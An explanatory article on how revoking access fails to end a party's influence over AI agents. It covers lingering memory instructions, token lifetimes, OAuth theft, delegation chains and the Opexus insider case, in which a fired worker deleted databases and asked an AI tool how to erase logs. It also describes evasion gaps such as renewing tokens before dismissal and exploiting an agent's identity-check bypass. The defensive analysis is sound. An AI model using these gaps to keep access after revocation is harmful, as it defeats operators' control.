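# Does revoking access end a party's influence over AI systems and operations?

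## What revoking access does, and what counts as influence

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission granted earlier. Organisations routinely revoke access, for example when an employee resigns, a supplier's contract ends or a laptop with a saved password goes missing. Once an administrator closes an account, the person who held it can no longer log in, but they may still influence what the system does. AI agents make it harder to tell whether that influence has ended. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a mail server or a payments database. Such agents may keep notes between sessions, start jobs that run for days and hand tasks to other programs, so there are more ways for a person's earlier decisions to keep affecting the system.

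Take an invented case. A company that sells kitchen appliances uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay small refunds. The company is the agent's operator, the organisation that configures and runs it, and for three years one engineer has done that work on the company's behalf. In March she leaves, and on her last afternoon the IT department closes her account. She is now the removed party. ("Party" covers any person, organisation or AI agent whose access somebody withdraws.)

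A good deal of her influence may remain after her access is revoked. A key that she copied into a script may still open the payments database. Keys, passwords, certificates and tokens are all credentials, meaning anything a system accepts as proof of permission. A system issues a token to a program, usually for a limited time, so that the program can act without a password. One of her tokens may have hours left in its lifetime, the period after issue during which systems accept it without checking again with the issuer. She may have delegated (passed on) some of her permission to a contractor or a second agent. A job she scheduled may start every night at two. The agent's memory, the stored records it retrieves in later sessions, may hold instructions she wrote. If she helped to train the model, her choices shaped its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Colleagues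 who like her may do her favours. She may also be the only person who knows why the agent goes wrong on the first of the month.

### The access check

Closing the account changes the outcome of an access check. In an access check, a person or program sends a request with a credential, and the system applies a rule to determine whether to carry out the action or refuse it. A 2017 post on the blog Habitat Chronicles gives the example of saving a file in Microsoft Word. When someone clicks "Save", Word sends the operating system a request to write to the file, and the operating system checks whether that user has write permission.

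*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes the same procedure mathematically. In its model, a table records which user may issue which command, and a function takes the current state, the user and the command and gives the next state. If the table does not allow the command, the function can leave the state unchanged. Revocation is a command that changes the table.

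A revocation matters only when a request arrives and the system checks its table of permissions. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* explains the security principle of complete mediation as checking every access every time, and warns against reusing a saved decision after the underlying authority has changed. This principle is harder to apply to AI agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that a single action by an agent may trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services. A check at the start of such a chain does not guarantee one at the end. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe operations that check a token when a program prepares them but not when they take effect. On their account, revoking a token establishes that its issuer no longer accepts it, but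 not what happens to credentials derived from it, saved decisions, or work that a service has already accepted.

### Permission and influence

Permission is what a system's rules allow a party to do directly. Influence is any effect a party's actions have on what the system does, with or without permission. The IT department withdrew the engineer's permission, but the company presumably wanted to end her influence.

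*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws a similar distinction in computer security. It separates permission from "authority", the effects a program may cause either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. Suppose Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob can in effect read the file without anyone breaking a rule, while the permission table still shows that he has no access. Whether Bob can read the file therefore depends both on who may message whom, which an administrator can look up, and on what Alice chooses to do. An analyst who knows only the permissions can reliably conclude that Bob cannot read the file if no chain of permitted messages connects him to it, but otherwise can conclude only that he might.

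Influence can also end while permissions stay the same. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob the use of a service, Carol. In the kind of system Miller and Shapiro describe, she can't take back a direct reference once she gives it to him. Instead, she gives him a small forwarding program that relays his messages to Carol, and she keeps a switch that cuts the forwarder's link to Carol. After she uses the switch, Bob may still send messages to the forwarder, but none get through. This pattern dates from 1974, and it creates a problem for auditors. In 1984 two researchers proposed giving a security officer, after an incident, a list of everyone with permission to access the compromised object. If that object were Carol, the list would omit Bob even while he could still reach Carol, because his permission was for the forwarder.

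Similarly, if the company prints the list of accounts that can reach its support agent and the engineer's name is gone, it has learned only about the engineer's permission. The engineer may still affect the agent in other ways, and "influence" is a better word for these than "authority". Zhou and Zhang use "authority" for the scope of what someone may access and do, and lawyers use it for an agent's power to bind the person it acts for. Miller and Shapiro also leave hidden channels out of their analysis, while influence includes them, such as a quiet phone call to a former colleague.

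### Two tests of success

The company could use either of two tests to tell whether a removal had worked. Under the weaker test, it worked if nothing the party does after the cut can change what the system does.

Goguen and Meseguer gave this idea an exact form, which they called noninterference. In the plain wording of SRI, the research institute where they developed it, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part sees afterwards. The definition compares two histories. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let purge(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users G, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees at the end of w. Then G does not interfere with another group H if

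out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u), for every sequence w and every user u in H.

Under this definition, G has no influence on H if, for every possible sequence of actions, removing G's actions and running the system again would leave what H can see unchanged. For the engineer, this means that nothing she could do after leaving would change what H can see. A quiet month after her departure shows at most that she did nothing noticeable in that month.

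For a departure, the deletions begin when access is cut. Goguen and Meseguer provide for this with a conditional version, which deletes a command only if a stated condition held when the user issued it. They use it to express what revocation should achieve: if someone entitled to withdraw a user's right to a command has just done so, the user's attempt to use that command affects nobody. This requirement covers only that command, whereas the weaker test covers everything the engineer might do, by any route.

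Before applying it, the company has to decide whose view counts. If the engineer tries her old password in April and the system refuses it, the attempt may leave a line in the security log, which anyone reading the log would see but customers would not. It makes sense to put the customers and the payments database in H and leave the log out. The company also has to decide where the system ends. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach works for mixtures of people and computers, but they do not try to describe what users learn by other means outside the system. A phone call from the engineer to the support desk counts as a command if the system includes the whole support department, but falls outside the analysis if the system is only the software.

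(There is a further wrinkle with language models. The same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a tester has to compare how often the agent does something over many runs. Two single outputs would not settle much.)

The stronger test also requires that the effects of what the party did before losing access are gone. Suppose the support agent's standard rule is to pass any refund above €50 to a person. Last autumn the engineer, tired of the queue, stored an instruction in the agent's memory to approve refunds of up to €200 without asking. In March the company closes her account, cancels every key she held and makes sure nobody takes requests from her. Assume this closes every route by which she could act. In April she tries to log in and fails. In May a customer asks for a €120 refund.

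| The engineer's actions that stay in the history | What the agent does with the €120 request |
|---|---|
| All of them | Pays it |
| Only those before the cut | Pays it |
| None of them | Passes it to a person |

The removal passes the weaker test, because nothing she does in April or May can alter the outcome, but it fails the stronger one, because last autumn's instruction still affects how the agent behaves. Even marking the instruction as withdrawn might not help. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined five agent-memory systems and found that none enforced such a mark by default.

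Taken literally, the stronger test would be an odd thing to want, because deleting everything the engineer ever did might leave no support agent. A more useful form of Goguen and Meseguer's definition deletes only chosen commands by chosen users. The company can pick the actions it wants undone, such as the refund instruction but not three years of bug fixes, and test for those. Even then, it may have to undo changes in many places. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they operate, argues that a rollback should cover the original memory, summaries, search indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, saved plans, shared files and outputs that have already left the system. The survey presents this requirement as motivated, but not proven, by existing studies.

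Scheduled jobs fit neither test neatly. If the engineer set up a nightly job in February and can no longer touch it, the job still runs in April without her, and the weaker test does not cover it. Zhu and Wang instead require a state in which no future protected action can depend on the withdrawn permission, even through work launched before access was revoked. Actions that a service accepted before it put up its own barrier remain, in their phrase, "historical facts". Their standard therefore covers the nightly job but not last year's refunds. It also applies only to services and effects within the scheme's boundary, which normally excludes a favour from a colleague.

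### Information that has already arrived

Before she left, the engineer had read the agent's full instructions, the suppliers' price list and a file of customer complaints. Revoking her access stops her from opening them again, but she keeps what she knows and what she has copied. To use a service, a person has to send it a request, which the system can refuse, but she can use data she already has without sending another request. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as limited by knowledge, not permission: if Alice can figure out which number she wants, whether it is 3 or someone's private key, she can have it.

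Zhou and Zhang explain that how much revocation can still prevent depends on how far an operation has got. Withdrawing access to a data source can block future reads, but information the workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. Revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, so stopping the request's effect takes the cooperation of the service executing it. Revocation cannot recall information that has reached its recipient. The company can sometimes make such information worthless, for instance by changing a key the engineer may have memorised, but it cannot change its customers' home addresses.

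What she remembers may also be enough to fail the weaker test. Suppose she knows that the support agent skips its identity check whenever a customer quotes an order number in an old format. She can still use that trick in the public chat window, where she needs no account or credential that could be revoked.

### When the removed party is an AI agent

The removed party can also be an AI agent. If the company retires its support agent, the system is everything that worked with that agent, including the payments database, the other agents and the staff. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats an enterprise agent as a "non-human employee" that needs formal off-boarding. It distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements, and warns that an agent whose access has only been revoked may keep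 its registration and trust relationships. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an AI agent as authorised also remains bound at common law to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing of the revocation. However, the case it cites dates from 1879, and the paper applies it to software by analogy.

An agent that has stopped, with no copy running anywhere, passes the weaker test automatically because it does nothing, but it may still fail the stronger one. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that staff may go on using categories and checklists built around a withdrawn system, that its outputs stay in the organisation's records, and that people who lost skills to it do not regain them when it goes. The paper is mainly conceptual, but it discusses two cases. Frimpong concedes that no independently verified account shows that Amazon's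 abandoned hiring tool affected later hiring. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-risk algorithm is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. The Dutch case is good evidence that harm can outlast a system that contributed to it, but weaker evidence that officials went on deciding cases as the algorithm had.

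## Credentials that keep working after access is withdrawn

A credential can keep working after its holder leaves, either because nobody cancelled it or because the cancellation has not yet reached the services that accept it. If the kitchen-appliance company overlooks the key in the engineer's script, that key may work for years, so the company needs a complete list of the credentials she held. Even if it revokes her token at five o'clock, the payments database may accept the token until six. To shorten that delay, the company has to change how its services check credentials, which makes them slower, less reliable or more expensive.

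### An account left open

Opexus, a company in Washington, D.C., supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. On 18 February 2025 it dismissed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in one online meeting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company had discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation. Opexus cut off Sohaib's access immediately but left Muneeb connected.

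Prosecutors set out what followed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). All times are approximate.

| Time on 18 February | Event alleged by prosecutors |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to reach the company network and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb opens an agency's database, blocks other users from it and deletes it |
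| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the server logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 p.m. | He starts copying about 1,805 government files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

The brothers' case is close to a controlled comparison, although they may have held different permissions to begin with. They worked for the same company, their employment ended in the same meeting, and a jury later found that Sohaib had conspired with Muneeb. Sohaib could not get in because his account no longer worked, but Muneeb still had a working account and destroyed records that dozens of people had relied on him to look after. The access checks worked as designed, since nobody had withdrawn Muneeb's permissions.

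In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, a company spokesperson conceded that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and said that Opexus had since retrained its human resources staff. It is less clear why the company failed to cut off one brother's access. Sohaib's conviction prompted the dismissals, so whoever ordered the cut-off may have had only his name, but that is a guess.

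Accounts of the timing differ. Dissent (2025), in *Virginia Twins Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, cites Bloomberg's reporting on an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. By that account, Muneeb deleted 34 databases while he was still on the call with human resources. Prosecutors say he started deleting databases about six minutes after his dismissal. If Mandiant is right, closing his account at the end of the meeting would have been too late to save those 34. Accounts also differ on how long he took. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict mentions "several hours", but according to the indictment he finished the deletions in just under one hour.

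Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, although Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, reports that he later wrote from prison to try to withdraw the plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department initially gave 9 September as his sentencing date. Its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated on 10 July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December without saying which brother it is for. The plea and the verdict establish guilt on particular counts but do not confirm every detail of the timeline.

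Closing Muneeb's account would probably have saved the databases, but he had other means of access. The files he copied that evening were on a laptop he had with him, so he may not have needed the company's network to reach them. Prosecutors allege that two days later he tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop. On 24 February he drove to Texas with a government identity card of the type federal staff use to enter buildings and log in to computers.

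He also took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. They belonged to users of a public website that Opexus ran for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints. Many people reuse passwords, and prosecutors allege that he got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times and tried the same passwords at hotels, airlines and banks. One charge concerns a flight he allegedly booked with a victim's air miles on 1 December 2025, more than nine months after Opexus dismissed him. Opexus could not have prevented that by changing Muneeb's own permissions, because the passwords were other people's and the airline had no connection with the company.

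### Connected applications

Unlike employees, who leave on a known date, applications that someone connected years ago tend to have no end date. Most such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act inside another without needing the user's password. The user approves the connection once, and the application receives tokens that it can renew for months. Nobody has to log in again, so a forgotten connection looks much like one in daily use.

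Salesloft let customers connect Drift, its chat assistant for company websites, to Salesforce, where many of them keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 thieves obtained the OAuth tokens for those connections and used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. The thieves didn't need customers' passwords, and their requests carried the credentials of an application the customers had approved.

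On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This also cut off customers whose data the thieves had not touched, but the companies did not have to work out first which tokens the thieves held. The exports that investigators reported continued until at least 18 August, so the dates are consistent with the revocation having ended the thieves' access but do not prove that it did.

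Revoking the Salesforce tokens could not cut off access through other credentials. Google's threat-intelligence group, which investigated the theft, announced on 28 August that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. They had used them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens separately. The thieves had also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys that customers had pasted into them. Each of these credentials had its own issuer, and each customer had to find and replace the ones it had exposed. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that also came through an outside application, Context.ai.

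For the kitchen-appliance company, this means that its list of what the engineer held has to include the applications she connected as well as the accounts in her name. If she once linked a reporting tool to the customer mailbox, the tool may keep its tokens after she goes. Some providers cancel such tokens when an administrator closes the account of the person who approved them, and others leave them alone. (Tokens that a program derives from another token raise a further problem, which belongs with delegation.)

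### Why services accept a revoked token

Even with a complete list, revocation is not immediate. OAuth applications usually hold two tokens. The application sends the access token with each request to a service, such as a payments database, and this token typically lasts from a few minutes to a few hours. The refresh token may last for weeks or months. The application sends it only to the issuer, which returns a new access token.

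A service can check an access token locally, without contacting the issuer. It verifies the issuer's digital signature, then reads the expiry time and the list of permitted actions to decide whether to allow a request. This takes a fraction of a millisecond and works even when the issuer is offline. But revoking a token does not change the copy that the application holds, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires.

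Alternatively, the service can check with the issuer on each request whether the token is still active, which is called introspection. A revoked token then stops working at the next request. However, every request requires an extra exchange of messages, and an outage at the issuer disrupts every service that depends on it. To limit these problems, services often cache each result for a minute or so, during which a revoked token can still work.

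RFC 7009, published in 2013, is an OAuth standard for revoking tokens. An application that no longer needs a token sends it to the issuer, which checks that the token was issued to that application and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. An issuer that supports both should also cancel the access tokens from the same approval when it revokes a refresh token. RFC 7009 defines no message to notify the payments database of a revocation, so a database that checks tokens locally keeps accepting the revoked access token.

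Revoking the refresh token is still worth doing because the application then keeps access only until its current access token expires. Otherwise, it could exchange the refresh token for a new access token every hour, indefinitely.

### How many actions can follow a revocation

The faster a holder can send requests, the more they can do before the credential stops working. In an hour, a person who clicks a button every ten seconds can make 360 requests, while an AI agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000.

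*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives a set of upper limits from this observation. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells login and access-management software. The paper compares tokens to the private copies of data that a computer chip's cores keep for speed. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies are out of date until something corrects them, and chip designers have several well-studied ways to limit how long that lasts. A token is a similar sort of copy, made when the issuer granted the permission.

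Let *v* be the number of actions per second. The most that a party can do after the issuer revokes its credential is then:

- *v* × *T*, if services accept the token until it expires, where *T* is its lifetime;
- *v* × *d*, if the issuer sends out a notice of the revocation, where *d* is the time the notice takes to arrive;
- *v* × (*d* + *c*), if somebody checks the token with the issuer at regular intervals, where *c* is the interval;
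- *n*, if the token is good for only *n* actions.

The results below are for a one-hour token, a five-second delay, a check every minute and a limit of 50 uses.

| Method | Limit at 10 actions a second | Limit at 100 actions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Send out a notice | 50 | 500 |
| Check every minute | 650 | 6,500 |
| Allow 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

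Only the use limit stays the same when the agent speeds up. If the agent has used *k* of its *n* actions when the issuer revokes the credential, it has *n* − *k* left. A faster agent uses these up sooner, but it must then ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses.

These are worst cases. If revocation comes at a random moment in a one-hour token's life, half an hour remains on average, enough for the agent to take about 18,000 actions at ten requests a second. Someone who suspects a dismissal is coming can get more time than that by renewing the token just beforehand.

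In the Opexus case, prosecutors place the dismissals at about 4:50 and the deletions between 4:56 and 5:52. If the company had closed Muneeb's account promptly but he had held a one-hour token, issued at 4:50, that the database servers checked only locally, he would have kept access until 5:50, two minutes before he finished. A five-minute token would have expired a minute before he began. He was working at human speed, deleting fewer than two databases a minute.

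A use limit, in turn, is weak against someone who uses the token rarely. A person who needs only one action a day can make a 50-use token last 50 days, and the engineer, if she wanted to do harm, might need only one action in total. A token should therefore have both a use limit and an expiry time, and stop working when it reaches either one.

### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulation that measures time in ticks. The best-known result comes from a simulated program that synchronises sales records at 100 actions per tick. The issuer revoked the program's credential at tick 0. After that, the program carried out 6,000 actions when the credential had a 60-tick lifetime, 2,400 with checks every 23 ticks, 500 when the revocation notice took five ticks to arrive, and 50 when the credential was limited to 50 uses.

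The results match the formulas exactly, as they almost had to, because the program always makes 100 attempts per tick and nothing in the scenario is random. All ten runs gave identical results. The simulation confirms that the code follows the arithmetic, but it doesn't measure a working system, where notices get lost and services fail to check. The headline finding, that a use limit cuts unauthorised actions by a factor of 120, is specific to the chosen settings (100 × 60 ÷ 50), and a different lifetime or limit would give a different factor.

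The match for regular checks is also less exact than it looks. The scenario sets the network delay at five ticks, and the prediction for sent notices uses that value, but the prediction for regular checks uses one tick. With a delay of five, the formula gives an upper limit of 2,800. The simulation produced 2,400, which is below that limit rather than equal to it.

Two further scenarios are more informative because they involve chance. In one, an attacker takes over a bank's payment agent, which belongs to a group of ten agents connected by delegation, and the issuer revokes access at tick 100. The agents act only about half the time. The methods' results were close together: about 15 unauthorised actions with notices, 30 with expiry, 32 with a use limit and 35 with regular checks. Expiry did slightly better than the use limit partly because the tokens lasted 120 ticks and had only 20 left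 when the issuer revoked access. Under the use limit, slow agents could also hold on to their unspent uses, and the longest delay before an agent found out about the revocation averaged 37 ticks, more than under any other method.

In the last scenario, agents suddenly start making 12 actions per tick, and a monitoring program notices and revokes their access automatically. After that, regular checks allowed about 11 more actions, a use limit 16 and notices 108. Notices did badly because each took ten ticks to arrive, while the regular check happened to fall within about two. Expiry allowed roughly 2,950, but that figure mostly reflects the simulation stopping at 300 ticks, since the tokens would have lasted 3,000. The results support Parakhin's conclusion that no ranking of the methods holds in every setting.

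Parakhin also recommends that any system taking more than about ten actions a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. This goes further than the simulations support. At a steady ten actions a second, a five-second token allows 50 actions after revocation and needs renewing after every 50, just like a token limited to 50 uses. The use limit is more useful when the agent's speed is unpredictable, as it may well be when someone has taken it over.

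### Shorter lifetimes, and what happened with web certificates

Shortening a token's lifetime is the simplest remedy, since services need no new software to enforce an earlier expiry time. Cutting it from an hour to five minutes reduces the agent's possible actions from 36,000 to 3,000, but programs must then renew their tokens twelve times as often. If the company ran 10,000 programs, its issuer would handle about 33 renewals a second instead of three, and if the issuer failed, every program would stop within five minutes.

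The web has faced a similar problem. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but news of the revocation then has to reach browsers. At first, browsers downloaded lists of revoked certificates, which grew long. Later they could check each certificate with the authority when loading a site, but this slowed pages down and revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting.

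A worse flaw in these checks was that most browsers loaded the page when the certificate authority didn't answer, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have made thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker in a position to impersonate a website can often block the check too, so the checks tended to fail in the situation they were designed for. Chrome stopped making them by default in 2012 and relied mainly on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sends out. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down the service that answered them in August 2025.

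The industry has turned to expiry instead. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days.

This is a good precedent for preferring expiry to messages that may not arrive, but only up to a point. Certificate authorities could ask for frequent renewals because software had already made renewal automatic, and a company whose staff still paste keys into scripts by hand can't do the same. Certificate authorities also don't control the billions of browsers that check certificates, whereas the kitchen-appliance company runs its own payments database and can require it to check with the issuer before every refund.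 The company might accept a slower check for refunds and keep local checks for price lookups.

### Limits, notices and heartbeats

Use limits need more infrastructure than expiry because someone has to count the uses. If several services accept the same token, they have to share the count, or the holder of a 50-use token can use it 50 times at each. Parakhin estimates that a limit of *n* uses adds one exchange with the issuer for every *n* actions, which is an overhead of 2% for a limit of 50 and 10% for a limit of 10.

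That is a share of actions, and the share of time can be much larger. In the sales scenario, the program performs 100 actions per tick, so 50 actions take half a tick. Parakhin's cost estimate assumes that a renewal takes a full tick, so a program that waited for each renewal would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. It could fetch the next batch early, but then it might hold almost 100 unused actions when access is revoked.

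As Parakhin acknowledges, a use limit also counts all actions equally, so someone who has taken over an agent can choose the 50 most damaging. Fifty uses would have been enough for Muneeb Akhter to delete dozens of databases. For an action that drastic, the sensible limit is probably one, which amounts to asking permission every time.

Sending notices only when someone revokes access avoids most of this routine traffic. The main standard for this is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. An issuer that supports CAEP can notify subscribing services that a user's session has ended, that a password or key has changed, or that a device no longer meets security rules. Each service still has to subscribe, match the notice to the right user and act on it. A service that never subscribed gets no notice and keeps accepting the token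 until it expires.

Microsoft runs a similar scheme across its own products. It aims to act on a revocation almost at once but warns that a notice may take up to 15 minutes to take effect, long enough for an agent making ten requests a second to make 9,000 requests. Because notices normally arrive well before a token would expire, Microsoft issues tokens lasting up to 28 hours to applications that can respond to notices. The longer lifetime reduces renewals and makes the scheme more resilient when the issuer is offline. But if a notice is lost, a revoked token could keep working for up to 28 hours, rather than the one hour possible with a one-hour token.

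An issuer could require every service to acknowledge the notice before treating the revocation as complete. But then a single offline service can delay completion, and an administrator must choose between waiting and declaring the revocation complete anyway.

With a heartbeat, silence has the opposite meaning. The credential works only while the issuer keeps renewing it, say every 30 seconds, and if a renewal fails to arrive the services stop accepting it. To revoke access the issuer just stops renewing. No message has to get through, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the network, and the agent at ten requests a second gets at most 300 more. In effect this is a very short lifetime with automatic renewal, and it shares the drawback of one. A 40-second network fault would stop the kitchen company's support agent as surely as a dismissal, possibly halfway through a refund. (Whether the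 payments service then finishes a refund it has already accepted is a separate matter, which concerns running jobs.)

### Device keys and shared secrets

Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy. An issuer can prevent this by tying a token to a private key stored on one device. The program using the token must then prove with each request that it has the key, so a token copied from a log file or a backup is useless on its own. The Drift thieves could not have used such tokens if Salesloft had kept the keys out of their reach.

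Tying tokens to a device protects against thieves better than against former employees. Muneeb Akhter had his company laptop and whatever keys it held, so a token tied to that laptop would have worked for him. Device keys do let an administrator cancel the device as well as the account, since services can refuse the device no matter which account its user logs in with. This approach requires adapting every application and service, and reissuing credentials whenever a laptop breaks.

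Secrets shared by several people or programs, such as the database key in the engineer's script, take the most work to revoke. If the support agent, the accounts software and two colleagues all use that key, the company cannot revoke it for the engineer alone. It has to create a new key, give it to everyone else who needs it and then cancel the old one. If it misses a program, that program stops working, and the company may find out from a customer's complaint. To avoid this, administrators usually let both keys work for a few days while they make the change, so the engineer's copy still works during that time.

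Separate credentials for each person and program make this much easier, because the company can cancel hers and leave the rest alone. But they have to be in place before she leaves, and they do not help with secrets that belong to outsiders. Opexus could make people choose new passwords for the complaints website, but not for a bank account where they used the same password.

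## Permissions the removed party passed on

Even if the kitchen-appliance company cancels all the engineer's credentials, other people and programs may still use permissions that she gave them. Suppose the company had let her export customer records and share that permission. Last year she gave it to a contractor who writes sales forecasts and to a reporting agent that exports figures every Monday. The support manager, who had the same permission from the company, also gave it to the reporting agent.

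These grants form a delegation graph. Each person, program or organisation is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The arrows start at the owner of the data, here the company. In most schemes a party has the permission as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows connects the owner to it. The contractor has one chain, through the engineer. The reporting agent has two, one through the engineer and one through the support manager. (The graph contains only grants that a system recorded. If a colleague quietly lends someone a password, no arrow appears.)

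### Three rules for withdrawing a grant

When the company withdraws the engineer's permission, its software has to do something about the grants she made.

| Rule | Contractor | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the engineer's own grant | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Remove everything that came through her | Loses access | Loses access |
| Keep whatever has another valid source | Loses access | Keeps access through the support manager |

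Removing only the engineer's grant disrupts nobody, but it leaves the contractor with access that no current employee approved. Removing everything that came through her is safer, but it stops the Monday figures even though the support manager's grant still stands. Keeping only the permissions that also came from another valid source avoids both problems, if somebody recorded where each permission came from.

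A system can also keep the contractor's grant on file but inactive while the engineer has no permission. If the company rehires her as a consultant in June, his access comes back with hers, even if no one remembers he had it.

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how a database can revoke a grant and still keep permissions that have another source. After a revocation, the permission records should look as if the withdrawn grant had never occurred. Suppose Ana, who owns a table, gives Xavier a permission and he gives it to Yasmin. If Ana withdraws her grant, the database in effect replays the history without it. In that history Xavier had no permission to give, so Yasmin loses hers too.

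Checking only whether each person has another grant can miss loops. Suppose Ana gives Xavier the permission at time 10, he gives it to Yasmin at time 12, and she gives it back to him at time 15. After Ana withdraws her grant, Xavier and Yasmin each still have a grant from the other, but neither grant leads back to Ana. Griffiths and Wade catch such loops by storing the time of each grant. When Xavier loses a grant, the database finds the earliest one he still holds that lets him share the permission, and cancels every grant he made before then. His remaining grant dates from time 15, so the database cancels his grant to Yasmin from time 12. It then repeats the procedure for Yasmin, who has no grants left, and cancels her grant to Xavier.

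Because the times of grants matter, a person can lose a permission that whoever passed it to them still has. In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, one person gives Xavier permission to read and add rows at time 15, and a second gives him permission to read and delete rows at time 20. At time 25, Xavier passes permission to read, add and delete rows to Yasmin. At time 30, a third person also gives him permission to read and delete rows. If the second person withdraws their grant, Xavier can still delete rows because of the grant at time 30. Yasmin can't, because without the withdrawn grant, Xavier would not have had permission to delete rows when he passed it to her.

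Ronald Fagin found a mistake in this scheme in 1978. The database recorded only the first time one person gave another a particular permission, so it could remove access that someone should have kept. Suppose Xavier receives a permission from Ben at time 10 and from Cara at time 20. He passes it to Yasmin at time 15 and again at time 25, but the database ignores the repeat. When Ben withdraws his grant, Xavier's only remaining permission dates from time 20, so the database cancels the grant it recorded at time 15 and Yasmin loses access. She should have kept it, because Cara's permission was enough to make Xavier's grant at time 25 valid. Fagin corrected the scheme by storing every grant, including apparent duplicates.

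Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from 2005, describes the basic mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of the time. Standard SQL, the usual language for querying databases, also lets an administrator request a revocation that fails if other people's permissions depend on the grant. This prevents those people from losing access unexpectedly, but the departing employee keeps her permission until somebody deals with theirs.

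### Choosing a rule to fit the departure

Someone who revokes a permission may want it removed even when it has another source. Griffiths and Wade describe a manager who gives someone a permission specifically to pass on to a subordinate. If the manager withdraws it, she expects the subordinate to lose it. But if a colleague had independently given the middle person the same permission early enough, the subordinate keeps it. The manager can't prevent or predict this because she can't see what other grants the middle person has received. To give her that control, a system would have to record which source each grant draws on.

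In 2001 Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified the possible rules by three questions, each with two answers, which makes eight kinds of revocation.

| Question | Milder answer | Stricter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who got the permission from her lose it? | No ("local") | Yes ("global") |
| Can the revocation override grants she has from other people? | No ("weak") | Yes ("strong") |
| Does the system also record a prohibition against her? | No, it only deletes the grant ("delete") | Yes ("negative") |

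*Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019) sets out all eight as step-by-step procedures. In the local ones, a final step ensures that everyone except the removed party keeps the same rights. Since every grant must still trace back to the owner, someone else has to become the source of the contractor's permission.

The right choice depends on why the party is leaving. It makes sense to keep the grants the engineer made if she is moving to another department. If the company has caught her selling customer data, it makes sense to cancel them and perhaps add a prohibition so that a friendly colleague can't restore her access. A local revocation leaves some of her influence in place by design, since the contractor has access only because she chose him.

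### Two organisations that look the same today

Any rule that depends on where a permission came from requires a record of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the current access list can't replace that record. It compares two organisations, each with a manager and an agent that has scheduled a data export.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
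| Grants | Organisation to manager; manager to agent | The same two, and organisation to agent |
| Who has access today | Manager and agent | Manager and agent |
| After the organisation withdraws the manager's grant | No chain leads to the agent | The direct grant to the agent remains |
| Correct response to the export | Refuse | Allow |

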